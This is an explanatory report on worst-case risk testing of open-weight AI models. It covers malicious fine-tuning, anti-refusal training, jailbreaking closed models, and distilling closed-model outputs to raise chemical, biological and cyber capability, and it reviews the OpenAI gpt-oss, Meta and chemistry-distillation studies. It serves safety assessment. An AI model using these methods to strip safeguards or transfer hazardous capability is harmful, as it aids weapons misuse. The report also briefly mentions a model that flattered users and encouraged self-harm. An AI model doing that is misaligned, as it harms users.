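# Adding closed-model distillation to worst-case tests of open-weight models

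## What is a worst-case test of open weights, and what is a distillation arm?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and retrain. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, describes them as capturing what the model has learned. A closed model stays on its provider's servers, and outsiders can use it only through a programming interface (API) or a product such as a chat application. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because the release leaves out the training data and the training pipeline (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). That makes little difference to misuse, since the weights are enough to run and change the model.

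Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can run a worst-case test. The developer's staff retrain the model for harm on their own machines, as an attacker would, and measure how capable it becomes in a dangerous field such as biology or cyber offence. The test usually has several arms, which are conditions that the assessor compares on the same evaluations. In a distillation arm, the assessor trains the open-weight model on the outputs of a stronger closed model and then evaluates it.

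### Release runs one way

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. A hosting site can make a model harder to find by taking it down, but copies on other people's machines keep working. The owners of those copies can also modify and repost them without the developer seeing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives this as the reason work done before release matters so much.

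A developer that releases a model's weights cannot recall them, and it also loses a closed provider's ability to filter what goes into and comes out of the model, watch for patterns of abuse and shut accounts. Anyone running downloaded weights can leave the filters off. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves, where anyone who downloads them can try to remove it.

### Why a test of the released version falls short

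A common way to estimate the harm from an open-weight release is to send the model unsafe requests and report how often it refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this measures only the version the developer ships. Their own model, gpt-oss, scored zero on a set of long-form biology questions because it declined to answer them, so the score is almost no evidence of what the model knows. An attacker can fine-tune (further train) the model to remove the refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards on open-weight models as much easier to remove than those on closed ones.

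Tse and colleagues therefore want assessors to judge an open-weight model by the capability that a well-resourced actor could extract from it. They sort possible misusers into four groups, from ordinary users who never modify the weights to actors with resources comparable to a developer's. They stress that these groups interact, because one professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user then only has to download. So even a developer who worries mainly about novices has to imitate a skilled attacker in the test. They also conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold when its capability at release is lower than would be required for a closed model.

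In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that worst-case assessment of open weights requires retraining the model to do harm, and that this practice is uncommon. They add that nobody yet knows how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

### Malicious fine-tuning

This retraining is called malicious fine-tuning (MFT), and Wallace and colleagues divide it into two parts. Anti-refusal training makes the model comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Domain-specific capability training is meant to make the model better at a dangerous subject. The material for the second part need not look dangerous, because general practice in science or security can also improve harmful skills.

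A model can score low because it refuses or because it lacks the capability. Before the gpt-oss release, the evaluation organisation METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method and asked the company to show which failures had which cause. An arm with only anti-refusal training shows the difference. If the score rises sharply in that arm and barely changes after domain training, the model already had the capability but was refusing to use it. If the score stays low until domain training starts, the domain training produced the gain.

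Assessors can choose between two main training methods. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example outputs. Suppose a cook writes several hundred recipes in cups and spoons, each followed by the same recipe in grams. SFT on these pairs adjusts the weights until the model is likely to produce the metric version when given the original. The model may then also convert recipes it wasn't trained on.

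Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. For example, a model can try each of a set of sudoku puzzles many times while a short program checks the grids. Training then makes the steps that led to correct grids more likely. This requires a reliable check but no written solutions.

The difference that matters here is where the answers come from. SFT minimises the average of −log *p*(*y*|*x*), where *x* is a prompt, *y* is the example answer and *p* is the probability the model gives to that answer. As Li and Liu (2026) observe in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, this objective does not specify where *y* comes from, so either a cook or a better model can write it.

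### Distillation, teacher and student

Distillation is the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for frontier developers, describes distillation as an efficient way to transfer skills. Much of its use is ordinary business, such as companies compressing their own large models into small ones that run on a phone. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, in the final training phase of its own open-weight model, Inkling.

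A developer distilling its own model can train the student on the teacher's internal activations or on the full set of probabilities behind each word. An outsider with a closed teacher gets only what the provider sends back. That still covers a good deal:

- Final answers. The simplest dataset pairs each prompt with the teacher's reply, and SFT can use it directly.
- Reasoning summaries. Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering, and some providers show users a shortened account of them. A summary conveys the outline of a solution and drops much of the detail.
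- Full reasoning traces, the intermediate steps themselves. They show how the teacher got to its answer, which makes them valuable training material, and for that reason providers usually obscure them.
- Tool-use records. When a model works as an agent, running code or searching the web, the log of its actions and their results shows a whole task from start to finish, wrong turns included.
- Judgments of the student's answers. The teacher can grade or criticise what the student wrote. The grades can serve as the reward in RL, so distillation does not have to take the form of imitation.

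A list of final answers to sudoku puzzles contains very little about how to solve them, whereas a reasoning trace contains the method. An assessor who collects only final answers may therefore get a low score more because the training data was limited than because the student model is safe.

### Drawing out ability and adding it

Training on a teacher's outputs can raise a student's score in two ways. It may elicit existing ability, so that the student does reliably what it could already do occasionally, or it may add knowledge or skill that the student lacked.

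Li and Liu give a useful account of where the boundary runs. RL on a language model commonly includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With that penalty, the ideal outcome of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

*p*₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*R*(*x*,*y*)/*β*)

where *p*₀ is the starting model's probability for the answer, *R* is the reward and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Training of this kind reweights answers that the model could already give. Say the right answer starts out a thousand times less probable than a popular wrong one and earns one more point of reward. It overtakes the wrong answer once 1/*β* exceeds the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is about 6.9, so *β* has to be below roughly 0.145. That can look like a sudden new ability on a benchmark, although the model was producing the right answer occasionally from the start.

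Some answers would take the model a billion attempts to produce. They have a tiny probability, but no affordable training run will ever sample one, and a reward for an answer that never appears has no effect. Li and Liu call the set of behaviours that a model can produce within a realistic budget its accessible support. SFT on a stronger teacher's outputs can add answers from outside that set to the training data. We can't determine from the formula whether the student then generalises from those answers or just memorises them.

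A harmless experiment illustrates the difference. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to match medical terms with their code numbers in a standard catalogue. For some terms, the model already had a faint association with the right code, and it learned all of these by the tenth pass through the data. It was still learning the other terms through the twentieth pass, and learned them less accurately.

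*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters for security. An attacker may be able to elicit a latent ability with very little data and computing power, whereas teaching a new one takes more information, and the resources needed are easier to predict. The two cases can look identical before training, because a model that lacks an ability and a model that has it but doesn't use it both score zero. The paper proposes telling them apart during training by adding up, over the training examples, how much worse the model predicted each one on first sight than the finished model predicts new examples. An assessor can compute this from ordinary training logs. The paper develops the measure on toy problems, so for now it is only a promising diagnostic.

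A teacher may elicit abilities the student already has, add new knowledge, or do both in one answer. For example, worked solutions might get a student that is weak at geometry to check each step using theorems it already had, or they might state a theorem it had never stored. If the closed teacher only elicits, a cheaper source of examples might work just as well, and the attacker gains little from having the better model. If it adds knowledge, the teacher's quality should matter much more.

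Distillation also matters for developers who filter hazardous text out of the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning biological hazards as safeguards applied after pretraining did. But a closed teacher model may have learned the material that the filter removed. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines conjectures that much dangerous biology rests on specific findings that a model gets from particular documents, though it concedes that a capable model might rederive some of it by general reasoning. If the conjecture is right, developers who rely on filtering have a particular reason to test what knowledge a closed teacher can restore.

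### The gap that a distillation arm fills

An assessor can carry out MFT with public datasets, some material from in-house experts and many of the model's own attempts. A real attacker can also pay to query a better, closed model. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning past even the more resistant safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how much the need for training data holds attackers back. A closed model can help meet that need. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in one hazardous domain, training an open model on a closed model's outputs narrowed the gap between the open model and an unrestricted closed one by roughly 40%.

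In the literature on tampering, Tse and colleagues and Casper and colleagues both list distillation as a way to alter a model, alongside pruning, quantization and merging. But they are concerned there with whether safeguards survive, and a model can lose every safeguard without becoming more capable. The distillation arm addresses the second part of MFT by measuring how much capability a better teacher can pass on.

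An attacker who can get useful material out of a closed model could also ask that model for help directly, but training a student has some advantages. The closed model refuses some requests, and its provider can monitor the rest. A trained student runs on the attacker's own machine, with no account to suspend, and other people can copy it. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same point when it warns of capabilities that spread without their safety measures. However, the same teacher data might also improve open-weight models that are already public. In that case, a high score in the distillation arm would reflect what attackers can already do more than what the developer's own release adds.

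### What the assessor has to choose

The assessor first chooses a teacher model. A stronger teacher has more capability to transfer, but the assessor may not have permission to train on its outputs, or the teacher may refuse to answer the relevant questions.

The result also depends on testers' access to the closed model, which can range from the public product to a helpful-only version with full reasoning traces. A helpful-only version doesn't refuse requests, and its developer usually shares it with selected evaluators at most. Testing with this high level of access gives a result closer to an upper bound, while testing with the public product gives one closer to what an outsider could do, so a single number can't serve as both estimates.

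The assessor also has to set a query budget, which limits use of the teacher by requests, tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure text) or money. How much a student learns depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs it trains on, so a small budget can make a risky model look safe.

Filtering determines which of those outputs go into the training set. Raw teacher data contains refusals and mistakes, and a student trained on refusals may learn to refuse. The assessor would then be measuring the teacher's tendency to refuse rather than the student's capability.

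The assessor uses control arms to find out what caused a gain. One control can keep the prompts and training the same but take the answers from a weaker model or from the student itself. Without it, the assessor could mistake a benefit of extra training for a benefit of the closed teacher. Another control trains a reference model, an open-weight model that people can already download, on the same teacher's answers to the same prompts. The developer needs this comparison to tell how much of the risk is new.

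## What have published open-weight risk assessments done about closed teachers?

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the model for harm in biology and cyber offence. It twice used a stronger closed model to make training data, but neither use amounts to a distillation arm. Meta has since released open-weight models and reported no malicious fine-tuning in its assessments of them.

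### The attacker in the gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for RL, the ability to collect data on a harmful subject, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can do a lot of further training on an existing one.

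To simulate this attacker, the team used the in-house RL system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Few outsiders could match that system, so the simulated attacker probably had better training tools than a real one would. The test was less demanding when it came to data, because Wallace and colleagues don't mention an attacker who gets training examples from a better model.

The study compares gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, the team used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it (using prompts to get around its refusals) or by splitting a harmful question into harmless parts. The main comparison is therefore between an attacker who retrains the open model and one who misuses the closed model. That comparison doesn't include an attacker who uses the closed model to train the open one.

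o3 was also the yardstick for the verdict. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a level called High. In biology, a model is at that level if it gives novices meaningful help towards making known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a retrained gpt-oss that scored below o3 would be below it too. But by then OpenAI was treating a newer closed system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A stronger potential teacher than o3 therefore already existed inside the company.

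In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI writes that determined attackers could fine-tune the models after release, and that a rigorous assessment should test a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify them. This standard is broad enough to cover a distillation arm, since training on another model's answers is one of the more obvious ways to modify a model.

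### Biology training and its results

The team began with anti-refusal training, an extra stage of RL that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

For the domain training, the researchers taught the model to search the web while it reasoned, because browsing had raised biology scores in OpenAI's earlier work. The training data included public and in-house biology question sets, browsing tasks from OpenAI's Deep Research product, and laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes.

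Wallace and colleagues then ran four biology benchmarks. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down) and scored lower on the other three. The one-point lead means little, because o3 comes first on that benchmark too in the model card, for which OpenAI tested the release version. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, when that model could also browse.

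Its weakest skill was working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. One of the four benchmarks tests this with 52 protocols that scientists wrote from their own lab work and that aren't available online. Twelve experts with doctorates answered a question on each protocol, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its threshold, which no model reached, including o3.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to the browsing tool and the removal of refusals. The training drew out knowledge the model already had and let it look things up. The study offers much less evidence about whether better teaching material could have added knowledge.

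Wallace and colleagues did test one possible gap in the open-weight model's knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the model's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been cut this way, and the two models got similar biology scores. Wallace and colleagues conclude that an attacker may not get quick gains from further pretraining on biology, though they list as a limitation that restoring the filtered documents might still help. If the cuts removed little of the knowledge these benchmarks measure, a closed teacher would have little to restore. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a model whose developer filtered much more aggressively.

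### o3 as a writer of exercises

o3 made the mistakes in the laboratory protocols. The team took existing protocols from the internet, had o3 insert errors and trained gpt-oss to identify them. They chose this skill because early experiments had shown it to be the furthest from expert level.

Having the teacher plant the errors is a sensible way to get training data from one that isn't very good at the task. The teacher can write an exercise with an answer key for an error it planted, even if it would often fail to find the same error in somebody else's protocol. On a related test, in which the model has to explain how to fix a faulty published protocol, OpenAI reports a median expert score of 42%, and o3 scored lower.

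The student learns much less from this than from a demonstration. gpt-oss was trained on the exercises with RL, but not on reasoning traces that showed o3 examining a protocol, considering several explanations for a failed experiment and settling on one.

Wallace and colleagues also don't report results for a model trained without the o3 exercises, so the paper doesn't show how much the exercises contributed. The retrained model still fell short of the experts at debugging. The paper doesn't report any SFT on a stronger model's biology answers either. Wallace and colleagues say they investigated SFT briefly but mention only cyber, which suggests that they didn't try it in biology.

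OpenAI used models to grade written answers in its evaluations, but Wallace and colleagues don't say what graded answers during RL. If a stronger closed model did, the biology arm included some distillation that the paper doesn't identify.

### The cyber trial with an unreleased teacher

For the cyber training, the team used RL to train gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the solver attacks a deliberately vulnerable program to recover a hidden piece of text. These challenges came from high-school and university competitions or had no assigned level. The team held back the professional challenges for the final evaluation and counted one as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 tries. They also tested the model on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many connected steps.

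The RL had little effect. The score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. OpenAI puts the gap between the retrained model and o3 at three percentage points. No model completed any of the cyber ranges unaided.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. Browsing rarely helped. The model didn't try it in 74% of cases, and it turned up something helpful in 4%. Most failures came from poor general habits, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as an agent, and more CTF practice didn't fix these habits.

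The team then tried SFT on solutions from a closed teacher, an unreleased OpenAI precursor to o3. The teacher attempted the high-school challenges and those with no assigned level, and the team kept only the successful attempts as training examples for gpt-oss.

The team also made a second version of the dataset, in which gpt-oss reworded each message before training. This was meant to reduce the mismatch in style, because another model's wording may be very different from the student's, and part of the training can then go into copying style.

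Neither version improved performance. The team also let the model choose among several possible next steps and gave it more attempts at each challenge. None of these methods, SFT included, added more than four points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

This trial comes closest to a distillation arm, but it was a weak test of what a closed teacher can add, mainly because the teacher wasn't far enough ahead. If SFT had raised the retrained model to o3's level, its score would have gone up by three points, which could have been indistinguishable from noise. Wallace and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals on some evaluations, especially the cyber ones, are several points wide. They don't give the precursor's score, but it would have had to be well above o3's for the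 trial to have much room to show a gain.

The choice of tasks made a gain even less likely. gpt-oss already did well on high-school challenges, and by keeping only successful attempts, the team favoured problems that were easier for the teacher. The final evaluation used professional challenges, where gpt-oss had the most need to improve. The RL pool had only 264 challenges, and the SFT set excluded the university ones.

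The teacher and the student were also closely related. OpenAI writes that it trained gpt-oss with RL techniques similar to those it used for o3, so the student may already have learned much of what the precursor could teach it. A rival company's model might have had different strengths. An outsider also could not have queried this teacher, because it was never on sale.

Finally, Wallace and colleagues report the trial at only one size. They don't say how many solutions they used, what would have happened with ten times as many, or whether the solutions included the teacher's full reasoning. An assessor therefore can't use this result to estimate a query budget or the effect of access. The result is also weak evidence against the gain that Kaunismaa and colleagues found when they trained an open model on a closed model's outputs.

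### What METR and the other reviewers asked for

OpenAI invited outside experts to review its method before the release. METR saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from a trial run on o4-mini. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication.

METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as high urgency. It thinks OpenAI implemented five of the six and partly addressed the other, a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had such thresholds internally but didn't share them.

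One of METR's urgent recommendations led to more use of a closed model. METR noticed that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA, which tests models on faulty published protocols. A model's ProtocolQA score could therefore decide whether it counted as High, so METR asked for training data that resembled the test. METR cites the protocols into which o3 introduced errors as OpenAI's response. This data targeted the skill that mattered most to the verdict, but METR had asked for more relevant data, not a stronger teacher.

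The other urgent items were about the reliability of ProtocolQA, the effect of extra computing power at test time, assumptions about the attacker, and how to separate refusals from real failures. None was a request for SFT on a better model's answers. The terms of the review may have discouraged such a request, since OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could implement in 14 business days with obtainable data. A test with a rival's closed model, which might have needed that company's permission, would have been hard to do under those terms.

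METR also notes that better-resourced actors were outside the scope. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. Similarly, a company could pay for a very large set of teacher answers, train an open model on them for a legitimate product and release the model. An attacker would then benefit from the teacher without querying it.

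According to OpenAI's model card, the three reviewers (METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang) submitted 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11. The card describes the main changes and the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI turned down. None of these is about training on a teacher's outputs, but OpenAI doesn't list all 22 recommendations, so a reviewer may have suggested it.

One of the rejected proposals comes close. A reviewer wanted OpenAI to calculate a combined score for closed and open models, counting refusals as zero and substituting answers from a model that hadn't refused. This would estimate what an attacker could do by switching between models without training any. OpenAI replied that closed models didn't refuse its harmless stand-in tasks, with one exception, so the combined score would reveal little about how far open models could fill in for closed models on malicious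 tasks.

That is a reasonable answer to the proposal. But if a closed model answers the harmless stand-ins, an assessor can collect its answers to similar questions as training data for distillation. OpenAI's finding suggests that a useful distillation arm in biology could have started with material that no safeguard would have blocked.

### How OpenAI judged the added risk

OpenAI also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would let people do more than they already could with open models. Wallace and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which were already public. On most of the biology benchmarks, at least one of these models matched or came close to the score gpt-oss had before its malicious fine-tuning.

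The team didn't fine-tune the other models, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do in the worst case. As a partial substitute, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with browsing. They argue that most differences in the set-up favoured gpt-oss, so any model that still outperformed it was more capable. That reasoning is sound for the training they did, but we can't infer from it which model would learn most from a closed teacher.

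Wallace and colleagues warn about this kind of comparison. If each developer checks only that its model is at most slightly riskier than the last one released, small increases can add up to a dangerous level of risk without any single release standing out. They recommend assessing absolute risk as well.

### Meta's assessments

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's case for releasing the weights of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes and reasons about code. The case rests almost entirely on comparing the model with three open-weight models that were already available (Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b). Meta's tests found Code World Model no more capable overall, and Meta concluded that the release would add little risk.

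In the later edition of its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta says it did no malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. It calls fine-tuning a valuable direction and plans to include it in future reports.

The assumption doesn't fit open weights well. As Tse and colleagues pointed out, a user who knows nothing about training can download a version that somebody else has trained. Wallace and colleagues mention several models that already have "uncensored" versions online. Meta's reasoning would make more sense for a closed model, whose users can't pass on altered copies.

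Still, Meta's comparison could survive this objection. If Code World Model is weaker than models that attackers already have, and retraining improves all of them by about the same amount, then it's still weaker afterwards. Suppose that the new model scores *a* and an existing one scores *b*, and that training adds *g*ₐ and *g*ᵦ to them. The new model stays behind as long as

*g*ₐ − *g*ᵦ < *b* − *a*

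so everything depends on how large its shortfall was to begin with.

In Meta's cyber results, Code World Model is often only slightly behind the best of the other models. It solved 10 of the 40 professional-level CTF challenges in Cybench, while the best of the others, gpt-oss-120b, solved 11. On Meta's private set of 12 exploitation tasks, it solved one and the best two models solved two each. One more success on either set would have closed the gap. The gap was larger on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, where Code World Model scored 63.6% and Llama 4 Maverick scored 70.5%. A teacher that raised Code World Model's score by seven points more than Llama's would have closed that gap as well.

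Refusals also complicate the comparison. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on a challenge instead of attempting it, and suggests that this may partly explain why the model solved none of the hard challenges on Cybench. The model may therefore be more capable than its score reflects. That would strengthen Meta's claim that its own model adds little, but Meta would have had to remove the refusals to find out. Meta writes that a fuller evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning for this reason.

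Meta made its next model in this comparison, the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, partly by distilling Muse Spark, a much more capable model that was then closed. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced the release on 10 August 2026.

Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B*, a repackaged copy of Meta's Muse Glimmer, includes Meta's model card. Meta writes there that Muse Glimmer falls outside its definition of frontier AI because it's generally less capable than Muse Spark, but that it assessed the model as a precaution. Meta rated the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower after running benchmarks. It inferred the same rating for cyber and loss of control because the teacher, Muse Spark 1.0, had received that rating and Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker.

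This inference is fairly reasonable for the model as shipped, because a student rarely outperforms its teacher across the board and Meta had benchmarks to compare the two. But the limit depends on the teacher being Muse Spark 1.0, and an attacker can train Muse Glimmer further on the outputs of any model they can access, including one that is stronger at cyber offence. Meta itself has since developed a newer version, which Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* assesses separately, with version 1.0 as a baseline.

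In biology, too, the gap depends on the test. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, Muse Glimmer scored 37.0%, against 48.0% for the much larger open-weight model Kimi K3. On the LAB-Bench version of ProtocolQA, it scored 80.2%, less than two points behind Kimi K3 and ahead of both models of its own size in Meta's comparison. Meta says that Muse Glimmer is strictly less capable than larger open-weight models. This is true on all six benchmarks Meta lists, but the margin on ProtocolQA is too small to conclude much about a retrained version.

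Meta does not report any malicious fine-tuning on the card and refers readers to a separate report on Muse Spark for its methods. The table therefore lists the model as "not reported", which means that its published account doesn't say whether malicious fine-tuning was done. Code World Model is listed as "not done" because Meta states that it left malicious fine-tuning out.

| Release | Refusal removal | Domain SFT | RL for harmful capability | Closed teacher | Reference models also fine-tuned |
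|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Done, with RL | Brief trial in cyber; not reported in biology | Done in biology and cyber | Solutions by a precursor of o3 in cyber; errors inserted by o3 in biology | Not done |
| Code World Model | Not done | Not done | Not done | Not done | Not done |
| Muse Glimmer | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Used to create the model; not reported as part of a test | Not reported |

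A developer may have tested distillation from a closed model and not reported it, for reasons of confidentiality or safety. METR removed a passage about differences between OpenAI's draft and the published paper because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. Wallace and colleagues withheld the retrained weights and described their method only in general terms so that the paper wouldn't serve as a guide for attackers. A developer that ran a distillation test could still report that it did, along with the type of teacher and the size of the gain, without publishing any of the training data.

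Meta's most recent release changes which teachers count as closed. On 15 October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, an 816-billion-parameter model that its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents as suited to coding and agentic work. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), the release came with software support for both SFT and RL. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights, and that the model passed release criteria based on the company's scaling framework. Mint doesn't describe any test of a retrained version.

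Two months earlier, only Meta could have trained a student on the full outputs of a Muse Spark model. Now anyone with enough hardware can run version 1.2, record its complete reasoning and the probabilities it assigns to each word, and use them to train Muse Glimmer or any other open model. No provider can limit their queries or close their accounts.

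## How much dangerous capability can an open model gain from a closed teacher?

The gain seems to depend mostly on how far ahead the teacher is. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a closed model's answers to harmless chemistry questions. On chemical-weapons tasks, the student made up 38.8% of the gap to the closed model. A cyber study OpenAI published in November 2026 suggests that a student can learn more from a closed model's hidden reasoning than from its visible output, though not under all conditions. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, gpt-oss gained nothing from a closed teacher's solutions, and that teacher was probably not far ahead of it.

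### The chemistry experiment

Kaunismaa and colleagues used four students: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The team started from public copies that no longer refused requests, so a student couldn't score higher just by refusing less.

The teacher in most runs was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, and most training sets contained about 5,000 of its answers. The team removed anything a model judged useful for chemical weapons, so the students trained only on harmless chemistry. The students then attempted eight harmful tasks.

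The paper reports the outcome as performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student after training − student before training) / (strong model − student before training)

The strong model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its refusals bypassed. If a student scores 20 before training and 40 after, and the strong model scores 70, the student has gained 20 of the 50 points that separated them, so its PGR is 40%. PGR is negative if the student gets worse and above 100% if it overtakes the strong model. The team calculated PGR for each of the eight tasks and averaged the results.

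Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average PGR, 38.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest, 24.7%. The larger model didn't necessarily learn more. A weaker student starts further from the strong model, so each percentage point of PGR represents a larger gain in its score. If the small model's gap was about 1.6 times as wide as the large one's, both models' scores rose by the same amount.

The team also trained the students without the closed teacher, once on questions and answers that each student had written itself, and once on open chemistry textbooks at school and undergraduate level. The amounts of text were roughly similar, with 9.7 million tokens from Claude, 14 million from the textbooks and 7.1 to 8.9 million from the students. Training without Claude's answers produced small gains at best, and some students got worse. So neither the extra chemistry text nor the fine-tuning procedure was enough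 to explain the gain from Claude's answers.

Other differences between the runs may also have affected the results. The students wrote their own questions as well as their own answers, so some of the difference could come from Claude choosing better questions. The textbook run also trained on continuous prose, while the test tasks ask for instructions.

### Teacher, subject and amount of data

Kaunismaa and colleagues varied the training data in several ways, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B as the student.

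| Teacher | Training answers | Average PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless chemistry, main set | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Harmless chemistry, same method | 47.2% |
| Claude 4 Opus | Harmless chemistry, same method | 71.1% |
| Classifier-guarded system | Harmless, different questions | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless, subject closest to the test | 33.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless, neighbouring subject | 28.6% |
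| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Biology | 16.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Inorganic chemistry, two sets | 11.2% and 7.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmful chemistry | 50.9% |

The choice of teacher made the biggest difference. The 71% figure for Claude 4 Opus measures how far Llama got towards Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance, not Claude 4 Opus's. Llama's gain was 1.83 times as large as with the older teacher. If Claude 4 Opus's lead over the untrained student was also 1.83 times as large as the older teacher's, Llama recovered the same share of its teacher's lead both times. Among OpenAI's models, too, each later release was a better teacher for the same student.

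This has an awkward consequence for release decisions. Suppose that training recovers a fixed share *p* of the teacher's lead. A student that starts at score *W* then reaches a danger threshold *T* once the teacher's score *S* satisfies

*S* ≥ *W* + (*T* − *W*)/*p*

If *p* is 40%, the teacher has to be 2.5 times as far above the student as the threshold is. A student at 20 would need a teacher at 70 to reach a threshold of 40. A released model could therefore pass this test one year and fail it the next, with the same weights, because better teachers had come out. For this reason, Kaunismaa and colleagues recommend frequent reassessment and suggest that open-weight developers allow for future closed models when they test. However, this calculation makes the strong assumption that *p* is fixed, which results from one main student on eight tasks can't establish.

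Some potential teachers are already past one developer's threshold. OpenAI rates two closed models from November 2026 as High in biological and chemical capability, according to the system card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That rating isn't on the same scale as the chemistry scores, so we can't use it in the formula.

The subject of the training data also mattered. Llama gained most from answers in the subject closest to the test and much less from inorganic chemistry. Biology answers helped slightly more than inorganic chemistry ones, but the difference is within the margin of error. Kaunismaa and colleagues take the smaller gains from more distant subjects as evidence that Llama wasn't just copying Claude's style. Claude's answers had a similar length and layout in every subject, so copying style alone should have helped about equally in every subject.

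The argument is fair, but the distant subjects did produce some gain. If Llama learned nothing relevant to the test from biology and inorganic chemistry, then between 7 and 17 points of the 33.7-point gain came from style or from general habits such as giving more detail. The rest, between half and about four-fifths of the gain, would depend on the subject.

Training on openly harmful answers gave 50.9%, compared with 33.7% for harmless answers from the same teacher. The team excluded the test chemicals from the harmful set, so the student couldn't simply memorise the answers. On these figures, a provider that blocked every harmful answer would reduce the gain by about a third. That would help, but the 17-point difference between harmless and harmful data is only about half the 32-point difference between the older teacher and Claude 4 Opus.

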